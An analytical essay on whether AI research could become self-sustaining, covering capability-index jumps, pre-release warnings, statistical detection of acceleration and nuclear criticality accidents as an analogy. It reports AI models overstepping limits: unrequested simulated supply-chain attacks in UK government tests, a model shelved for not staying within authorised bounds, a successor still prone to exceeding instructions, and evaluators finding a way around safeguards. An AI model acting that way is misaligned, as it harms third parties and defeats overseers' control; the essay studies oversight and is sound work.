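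In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8, though the gap between the two models equaled about four months of ordinary progress. But Anthropic had had a powerful unreleased model, Mythos, since at least April, when Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* described the White House as "scrambling to gain access" to it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. The jump that customers saw in June had therefore probably happened inside Anthropic at least two months earlier.

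### How large are the steps?

The best public record of these steps is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual tests typically become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale. It sets the units arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, as Globaia explains, so a score is useful only in comparison with another model's. Epoch AI dates the current pace of 14 points a year from the first reasoning models, in September 2024. In an earlier analysis, it dated the faster pace from April 2024 and estimated it at about 15 points a year.

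The table compares the step to OpenAI's o1 with the steps between record-setting models in the first half of 2026. The last three columns are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Record-setting model | Released | Score | Step (points) | Equivalent progress at 14 points a year | Time since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 months | 3.2 months |
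| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 months | 1.8 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 months | 0.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 months | 1.5 months |

The step from o1-mini (136.6) to o1 is the largest between reasoning models. It equals about five months of progress, but o1 came three months after o1-mini, so it was only about two months ahead of where steady progress from o1-mini would have led. None of the 2026 steps equaled even three months of progress.

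A bigger surprise had begun just before o1. Until September 2024, the record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. With o1-mini and then o1, it rose by 12.7 points in six months. Models without reasoning were improving by only about 6 points a year, so the same gain would have taken them two years. Epoch's trend line for those older models stood at about 134 in mid-December, with a 90 percent prediction interval that ended near 139, but o1 scored almost 143. The surprise came from a new training method, the kind of change that trends are worst at predicting, although o1-mini and o1-preview gave the public three months' notice.

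Later models have stayed close to the new line, which Epoch fitted to record-setting models released up to June 2026. The line gives a score of 165.3 for early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166.

In November the three big US developers released new flagship models within ten days (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI's own tests suggest an ordinary step, with gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 percentage points on one test of professional work and 6.2 on another (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

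The index is too imprecise to settle the question alone. Epoch's trend line reaches 168.0 in mid-November, but the prediction interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1, so a model could score an o1-sized step above the line and still be consistent with it.

The record combines results from several companies, but a self-sustaining loop would probably start inside one. A single company's steps are larger than those in the combined record because rivals release models between its own. Google's best score rose from 145.8 in June 2025 to 153.1 in November, a gain equal to six months of progress. Because nearly six months had passed, Google's researchers were no further ahead than steady progress would have put them.

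So far, competition has made the public steps smaller. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 led the index for about a year and o1 for just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

### Sharp jumps on single tests

Individual tests can change much faster than the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software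 that connects a model to the test.

Yet Opus 5 was a typical model overall. It came out five and a half months after Opus 4.6 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index, which is almost exactly the average pace. Anthropic also released several models in between, so the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may have come in more than one step.

Cybersecurity is a more worrying case because the skill itself is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how quickly they are getting better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two models "substantially exceeded both" of AISI's trends. Anyone relying on a trend that had held for earlier models would have had too little warning of these two.

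The size of a jump also depends on where a test is hard. Indices of this kind usually assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability at which a model gets half the questions right, and a is the steepness of the curve. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index score of 138.8 solves 8 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with a score of 142.0 solves 19 percent. Two models can't establish a curve, but one drawn through them shows the effect. An o1-sized step would raise a score of 1 percent to only about 6 percent, and the same step would raise 19 percent to about 61.

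Scores reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) show the effect. Between roughly the start of 2025 and late that year, the best score rose from about 5 to 25 percent on one expert exam and from about 75 to 85 percent on another. The first gain looks like a breakthrough and the second like routine progress, though both happened in the same year.

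This explains part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3, but probably not all of it. On the FrontierMath curve, the 6.6 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 would raise a score of 0.5 percent to about 4 percent, far short of 30. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise much more steeply with capability, or Anthropic's models improved unusually quickly at what the test measures. Fable 5.2 also improved unevenly. It scored 64.9 percent on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 for Fable 5.1, but rose only from 56.3 to 69.9 on a coding benchmark, according to Hindustan Times.

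### Is a jump in a score a jump in ability?

Researchers first argued about this over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

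Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives zero to a sum with one wrong digit, just as it does to a random answer. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores improved smoothly with scale. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

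This helps with measuring warning signs, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. A developer can hand over to AI only the work it can finish, so a sudden rise in finished research tasks would raise k suddenly even if the underlying skill had grown smoothly.

Later work complicates both sides. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, models of the same size either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. The chance of success changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden leap. Developers train their largest model once, so they can't tell from that run alone whether they were lucky. Training several smaller models could show that the odds of success were improving.

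A score can also jump without any change in the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the software around the model, and 99.9 percent with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Scores also depend on thinking time. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another combined index, run by Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With a slightly lower thinking setting, it only ties with its rivals at 62, as thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A developer that tests a new model with a poor harness or too little thinking time could therefore underestimate it, and discover the rest of its ability when its researchers start using it.

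More often, models do better on tests than at useful work, so a model can set a record on the index while people still do most research jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and her co-authors explain that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. In the follow-up test, Hong found that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

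Progress is also uneven within a single model. GPT-6 Astra set the overall record, but it scored 170 in mathematics and only 164 in software engineering, where Lee finds Fable 5.1 ahead at 167. Much of AI research is software engineering, so Astra's overall score probably overstates how much it added to that research.

The error can go the other way. Fable 5 raised the record by only 0.8 points. Yet the newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it a step change because of its long sessions on very difficult problems. Fable 5 scored almost five points higher than Anthropic's previous model, so Karpathy's judgment and the index may both be accurate. Long problem-solving sessions are also closer to research than most benchmark questions.

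For the threshold, it matters whether the share of research that AI can do rises smoothly, like the index, or steeply, like the score on ARC-AGI-3. Research consists of many tasks of different difficulty, and an average over many steep curves is usually smooth, so the share is more likely to rise like the index. But if a single weakness, such as losing track of a project after a few days, keeps AI from doing most of the tasks, a model that overcame it could take over many of them at once.

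Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on which measure k follows. Suppose k for AI research is 0.3 and rises in step with the index, reaching 1 after two years of average progress, or 28 points. A single model could take k all the way to 1 only if it were a bigger step than the 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An o1-sized step would add 0.15, so it could cross the threshold only from a k of at least 0.85, where the loop would eventually multiply the effect of outside effort almost sevenfold. The developer would have plenty to measure before such a step. However, with three-month loops, only about three rounds would fit between a k of 0.7 and the threshold, too few for the full effect to appear. If k rose like the ARC-AGI-3 score instead, one or two models could take it from 0.3 to above 1.

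### Who gets the warning?

The loop starts when a developer's own researchers begin using a new model, which can be months before the public does. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing, and that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what the company must report. A test just before public release can therefore come too late to warn of self-sustaining research.

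The Hugging Face attack had already shown that a model can do damage before its release. Tests of that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did give OpenAI a warning. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on September 1 and began the rollout two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

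The public had almost four weeks' notice, and OpenAI used the time to tighten its safeguards. But OpenAI could only pause internal work that had already begun, so some of its staff had been using Astra before the warning.

Outsiders learned other important results only after the release. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on outside software suppliers, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) dates AISI's report to September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began. Outsiders would want advance notice of a more than fourfold rise between two models.

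Evaluators who get early access can't necessarily act on what they find. AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April and found it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI also found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that OpenAI was free to release the model whatever the evaluators thought.

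In the clearest case of a test changing a developer's plans, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The test detected a fault in behaviour rather than a large step in ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after the report, and thezvi still finds that model prone to going beyond its instructions. A company can also use a model in its own research after cancelling its release.

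All these tests looked for dangers that somebody had thought of. In late 2026, US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption methods after unexpected advances in cryptography. Before the details were clear, thezvi concluded from this in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering in advance. A developer could likewise miss a jump in research ability if its tests covered coding but the new model was much better at choosing experiments.

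Outsiders would get more notice if they could see measurements from between releases. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is another way of expressing training loss, so it changes smoothly, and a developer can calculate it long before release. But base models have not yet had post-training, which produced the leap to o1, so a perplexity chart would not have shown the largest surprise of recent years.

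### Larger steps if AI does the research

Past progress came in small steps, but that may change if AI takes over more of the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that AI-driven research would make the jumps in capability between releases larger, removing the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

The arithmetic supports the first half of this. At ten times today's pace, Epoch's index would rise by 140 points a year. With a release every two months, each step would be about 23 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released 29 months apart. With the invented figures above, such a step would raise k by almost 0.6. To keep steps at their present size, developers would have to release a model every six days.

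Developers might do something close to that, since competition has already pushed them towards smaller and more frequent releases. This weakens Ord's conclusion less than it seems to, because people need weeks or months of using a model to learn from its faults. The signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack built up over eight weeks without anyone putting them together. If progress were ten times faster, eight weeks would bring as much of it as a year and a half does today, and the models people were learning from would be long out of date.

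The argument also assumes that AI has already sped up research a great deal. It therefore barely applies to the first model to cross the threshold, which people would still have developed at something like the present pace. It applies to later models, for which the tests would be too slow. In the 27 days between OpenAI's first statement about Astra and the start of its release, research at ten times the present pace would have added about 10 points to the index. By the time customers received Astra, OpenAI's researchers could have been using a model further ahead of it than o1 was of o1-mini.

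## If AI research became self-sustaining, how soon could anyone tell?

One published estimate is that fully automated research would take about a year and a half to reach ten times the present pace of progress. That is slow for a chain reaction, but the early months would look much like ordinary progress. An ideal observer could recognise the acceleration with more than half of the expected time left if AI improved in many small steps, but only after most of that time had passed if it improved in a few large ones. Real observers know much less, and the figures that developers have published don't settle the question.

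### Where the 17 months come from

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's analysis of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 percent credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With research fully automated, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, where A is software quality. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. A tenfold pace needs log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training compute from software improvements alone. The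 total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + ... + 0.76⁸) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of the speed-up comes late. The first three doublings take more than ten months and raise the pace to 2.2 times its starting value. The last three take about two months and raise it from 5 to 11 times the starting value. The formula would then fit infinitely many more doublings into less than two months, so it must fail before those months are over.

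The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research from the first day, yet the pace on that day is still today's.
- Research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This makes sense if better software lets the same chips run more copies. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" if better software makes each system more capable instead.
- Neither compute nor data holds research back.
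- The value of r stays at 1.39, although it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.
- Every improvement speeds up research at once.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas duplicated work should make progress less than double. A likely reason is that compute grew along with the workforce, so the estimated effect of adding researchers includes gains that came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high, but they also list errors that would make it too low, such as leaving out progress in post-training.

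The speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β as well as r. The table repeats the calculation, changing one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| r = 1.2, same β | 31 months |
| r = 1.9, same β | 9 months |
| Same r, but λ = 0.6 | 37 months |
| Software efficiency initially grows 3.5-fold a year | 25 months |
| Software efficiency initially grows tenfold a year | 14 months |

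The last two rows use the range of estimates that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects for the whole training process. The growth rate of software efficiency also affects r, because on a steady path r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort triples each year, software growth of 3.5-fold a year gives an r of 1.1, and tenfold growth gives 2.1. An estimate for pre-training alone, 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, gives 0.8. Researchers would need to determine how fast software is improving today before they could say which side of the threshold full automation would fall on.

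*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this uncertainty affects the date. As an illustration rather than a forecast, it fits a probability distribution to the first of the three intervals for r, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time until the model reaches infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years, because growth accelerates very slowly when r is only just above 1.

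The model also includes a fixed delay before improvements take effect. As in Ord's analysis, this delay keeps the pace of research from ever reaching infinity. With a delay of three months, the pace doubles about every 6.4 months once growth settles into its long-run pattern, so a tenfold increase takes about 21 months.

### How many ideas must an observer see?

Li and colleagues then ask how early anyone could distinguish an acceleration from steady growth. In their model, software improves through separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies software quality by 1 + h and, if research is accelerating, also raises the average rate at which further ideas arrive. The increase in the natural logarithm of that rate per idea is

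ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h).

If each idea doubles software quality, ℓ is 0.27 and the rate rises by 31 percent with every idea. If each idea improves quality by 1 percent, ℓ is 0.0039 and the rate rises by 0.4 percent.

The observer records the wait before each idea and, after n ideas, chooses once between two explanations. Either the average rate has stayed constant, which gives steady exponential progress, or it has risen by a factor of e^ℓ with each idea since the start. The chance of error must be at most 5 percent whichever explanation is true. The number of ideas needed follows in four steps.

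1. A single wait is weak evidence, because random waits of this kind vary by about as much as their average length.
2. After k ideas, acceleration has raised the logarithm of the rate by kℓ. The evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, (kℓ)².
3. Over n ideas, the evidence adds up to about ℓ² × (1² + 2² + ... + n²), or roughly ℓ²n³/3.
4. A given error rate requires a fixed total of evidence. So n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and n to ℓ^(−2/3).

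For small ideas and a 5 percent error rate, n is about 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3).

If ideas are smaller, the observer therefore needs a longer record but can decide after less total progress. If ℓ falls to an eighth of its value, the observer needs four times as many ideas, and the total rise in the logarithm of the rate, nℓ, is half as large. The expected time left at the decision, as a share of the original expected time, is e^(−nℓ), so this share increases as the ideas get smaller.

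The table gives the exact results for λ − β = 0.39 and the same initial pace in every row. The pace at the decision is calculated from the other columns.

| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Pace by then | Average time left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months | 33% |
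| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs nine ideas to tell whether research is self-sustaining, and by then research has already passed the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If each idea improves quality by only 1 percent, the observer can tell before the pace has even doubled. "Time left" in the table runs until the model reaches infinity. Real AI will not reach infinity, and software could become dangerous earlier, leaving less time than the table suggests.

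This is the closest formal counterpart to the difference between slow and abrupt assembly. With many small ideas, an observer can build up a long record before much has changed, as Fermi did by measuring his pile layer by layer, but with a few large ideas there is almost no record until the change is enormous. Fermi, however, took his measurements before the pile went critical, whereas research in this model accelerates from the first idea. Even in the best row, then, the observer recognizes the crossing only after it has happened, though still early.

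Recognition must also come early enough to allow a response. With doubling-sized ideas, there is a 95 percent chance that the time remaining is at least 2.15 times the current expected doubling time, or just under ten months when the doubling time is 4.5 months. To have the same chance of being ready in time, a response that took a year to prepare would have to begin while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months, which is longer than the starting value in the 17-month calculation. A government that waited for full automation before starting to prepare would face a 14 percent chance of running out of time.

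### What real observers don't know

Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the observer, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the original rate and the exact value of ℓ that acceleration would produce. They suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who had to estimate the original rate from the same record would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. That increase would cut the share of time left in the table from 60 to about 45 percent for 1 percent ideas, and from 9 to about 2 percent for doublings.

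If ℓ could be any positive number, no record of fixed length would be enough to detect acceleration, since a slight enough acceleration looks the same as steady growth. The test also assumes that acceleration began with the first idea and that the observer decides only once. An observer who checked again after every idea, without knowing when acceleration might start, would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

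The theorem limits what an observer can learn from the timing of ideas alone. A real monitor might get an earlier warning from evidence the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing or how well a new AI system performs before anyone uses it.

The size of the ideas in AI research is unknown, and Li and colleagues treat h as a free parameter. At the initial pace, 1 percent ideas would arrive about every two days and doublings about every four and a half months. A developer's staff may see something like the 1 percent ideas as they test small changes to training methods, whereas the public sees a new model every few months that combines many changes. Releases that combine small ideas come at more regular intervals than single large ideas would, so the public might do better than the table's row for doublings suggests, but no better than an insider with the full record of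 the same ideas.

The public may see even less in future. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. According to the abstract, 17 expected developers and governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about public release, half expected developers to keep such models internal and a fifth expected them to release them. Ten of the 25 gave the shortage of compute as a reason to keep models internal. Another ten said that developers would need to release their models to earn revenue and attract investors.

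Outsiders who watched economic growth or employment could also miss a self-sustaining loop entirely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve AI training from the broad ones that raise economic output. Training improvements are relatively easy to check by computer, so progress on training could accelerate while AI remained poor at work that needs scarce data or human judgment.

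### What acceleration can't show

Even if an observer detects acceleration, Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, returns over a finite period can't show whether growth is heading for a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. That depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, including at levels nobody has reached. Suppose a measure of capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Many economic models would imply a singularity, but if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would always remain finite.

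Ord's argument matters less for giving warning than for declaring an explosion under way, or ruling one out, from a few months of data. A tenfold pace would be dangerous whether or not a singularity followed, and an observer can measure that pace. Ord accepts that strongly increasing returns are some evidence for a singularity, but thinks the evidence is limited. He also argues that results near the threshold depend on tiny differences, while measurements of AI are rough. The same problem applies to k.

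A real acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose that training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. However much that process improves, training will still need at least half the original compute, so overall efficiency can at most double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts" and describes them as likely. An observer could correctly detect a spurt but mistake it for the start of a much larger acceleration.

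The choice of scale can also create or hide an acceleration. If a system goes from one failure in 10 hours of work to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, the time between failures grows tenfold at each step. But the chance of completing an hour's work without a failure rises by less each time, from about 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures, and could go to infinity even if the system had only become perfectly reliable at a narrow set of tasks. A test such as Li and colleagues' is therefore meaningful only if the observer fixes the scale before looking at the data.

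### The readings so far

The strongest published attempt to measure the whole loop, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concludes that AI research was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Cunningham and his co-authors multiply three quantities:

- the return to research effort, which corresponds to r;
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

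When the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and compute stop growing. They calculate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch's capability index raised AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the first coding agents.

At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9 percent gain in research productivity per point compounds to more than a threefold gain each year, and a 15 percent gain per point compounds to a sevenfold one.

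The product of the three quantities corresponds to θr in the growth model, and so to k. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a k of about 0.6. If that were right and the loop had time to settle, it would multiply the effect of outside effort by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. This conversion is an inference, and it is sensitive to small errors. The gain of 9 percent per point is based on engineers' reports, and if the true gain were 12 percent, k would be 0.8 and the multiplier would double to 5. Cunningham and his co-authors call their own calculation rough and back-of-the-envelope, and they find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

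Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the same analysis, so their judgment is not independent confirmation.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company's index of the AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If it rose by the same number of percentage points over the next six months, it would reach about 51 percent. If instead the odds, the ratio of work Claude leads to work it doesn't, grew by the same factor, the share would reach about 92 percent. Six months of data isn't enough to tell which projection is better.

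The share also doesn't translate directly into k. Treating 26 percent as θ and taking r to be 1.39 would give a k of 0.36, well below the 0.6 calculated from engineers' reports. Part of the gap may come from work that AI assists without leading. The two figures also measure different things at different companies and times.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. It also reported more experiments and more complex delegated tasks. Li and colleagues stress that running time does not measure effective research labour, because an agent can spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour, or the reverse. OpenAI notes that growing compute complicates the comparison and that people still direct the work.

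### Why these are weaker than a neutron count

Fermi could compare his counts because the neutron source stayed constant, but the inputs to AI research keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that total staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of chips about 3.3-fold. Allowing for that growth requires knowing how developers divide their research spending, and the paper reports that no data is available on the share spent running AI models.

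The measuring instrument can also change, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for its index. If a newer model gives higher ratings to the same work, or describes its own contribution more convincingly, the index can rise without any change in the research. Repeating the ratings with a fixed model, and having people check a sample, would show how large this effect is. Developers also choose which figures to publish and when. Some of the more sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that dependence on investors gives developers a reason to exaggerate, although a developer worried about regulation could have a reason to understate.

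Neutrons are also much easier to count than ideas. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Three of the manuscripts were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. An observer counting advances could reasonably have recorded 722, 719 or 372, and none of these counts measures how many results matter. Improvements to AI training raise the same problem, and outsiders usually can't inspect them.

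One researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a limit on automated research is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it should represent. The share of research that AI does, for example, is concrete but doesn't show where research becomes self-sustaining. A neutron count rises more and more steeply near criticality, but this share could pass the critical value without any change in its trend.

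In the growth model, the loop becomes self-sustaining when θ reaches 1/r. If AI's share of the research were an accurate measure of θ, people would still be doing 17 percent of the work at that point with an r of 1.2, 28 percent with an r of 1.39, and 47 percent with an r of 1.9. Two observers who agreed on AI's share could therefore still disagree about whether the loop had become self-sustaining if they had different estimates of r.

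## Can scale-ups be taken in steps small enough to measure?

Observers who disagree about r can't agree on where AI research becomes self-sustaining, but a developer can still limit how much it changes between measurements. Nuclear experimenters have worked this way since Fermi. After each addition of material, they predict the critical point and use the prediction to decide how large the next addition may be. AI developers once had a rough version of this rule, based on training compute, but have replaced it with looser ones.

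### How experimenters choose the next step

*Procedure for Critical Experiment* gives instructions for starting a reactor. The staff first check that their counters are stable and respond to a neutron source, and list which instruments can sound an alarm or shut the reactor down. They add most of the uranium only after these steps, in increments, updating their prediction of the critical mass as they go.

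A step can be safe even if the prediction behind it is badly wrong. In the earlier control-rod example, the first two readings put the critical point at 22 inches, but it was at about 13. Suppose the operator moves the rod at most half the predicted remaining distance at each step. From 2 inches, the operator can move it 10 inches, to 12, which is just short of criticality. The rule works as long as the prediction overstates the remaining distance by less than a factor of two.

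Experimenters also need a way to undo a bad step. The American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2026) interprets the American standard for critical experiments as requiring each automatic safety device to be able to shut the assembly down by itself. The device must take the assembly below criticality by at least the margin between ordinary and prompt criticality.

### When the check failed or nobody made it

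*A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), by American and Russian specialists, covers 60 accidental chain reactions. One at Los Alamos in 1952 shows the value of the inverse plot. A team working by remote control assembled nine uranium plates, then ten, then eleven. A plot of the readings would have shown clearly that eleven was too many, but nobody had drawn one, although the rules required it. The team relied instead on a calculation in which two people had independently made an error. The team was at a safe distance, and nobody was hurt.

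Louis Slotin had no such protection. On 21 May 1946, also at Los Alamos, he was showing several people how to create a critical assembly by hand. He was lowering a beryllium shell, which reflects escaping neutrons back, over a plutonium sphere, with one edge of the shell resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the assembly became supercritical. Slotin probably separated the pieces within half a second, but he died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received significant doses of radiation.

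The same sphere had already killed a colleague, Harry Daghlian. In August 1945 he was stacking reflecting bricks around it when the neutron counters showed that the last brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he moved the brick away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. Daghlian had heeded the warning, but nothing stopped the next step from happening by mistake. Later experimenters worked up to a quarter of a mile from the assembly, and accidents there did them no harm.

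The accident at Tokaimura in Japan, on 30 September 1999, involved small steps that nobody measured. Three workers at a fuel plant were preparing a uranium solution in seven batches, each within the legal limit for a batch. The licensed procedure was to store the solution in columns shaped so that a chain reaction couldn't start. The columns' drain was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers, so the workers poured the batches into a wider tank with a stirrer instead. The first six batches caused no trouble, but the solution became supercritical near the end of the seventh.

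The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until emergency teams drained the water jacket around the tank. Two of the workers died, 82 and 210 days after the accident. The plant's licence described such an accident as not credible, so the company hadn't prepared for one, and outside experts had to bring neutron detectors from nearby facilities. McLaughlin and colleagues also blame pressure to work more efficiently and a weak understanding of criticality at every level of the company.

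The batch limit failed at Tokaimura because it restricted the amount added in each step without accounting for the uranium already in the tank. It was also set for a particular container. The full quantity would have been far below criticality in the columns, so the choice of tank mattered as much as the amount of uranium.

Taking small steps can fail too. At Hanford in 1951, operators withdrew a control rod in steps but didn't wait long enough between them. At Livermore in 1963, a team had taken seven measurements in a stepwise approach, and the eighth step also looked normal. Then some metal rings, which had probably caught on the moving part, settled into place and made the assembly highly supercritical. The case closest to the missing warning in a weapon is a 1954 accident at Los Alamos, in which an operator apparently made a supercritical assembly more reactive before any chain reaction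 had started.

Accidents in fuel processing still became much rarer. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one a year, but since the mid-1960s there has been about one a decade. The review credits safer vessel shapes and specialist safety staff, among other changes. According to ANS's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the most recent criticality accident reported anywhere was the one in 1999.

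### The rise and fall of compute triggers

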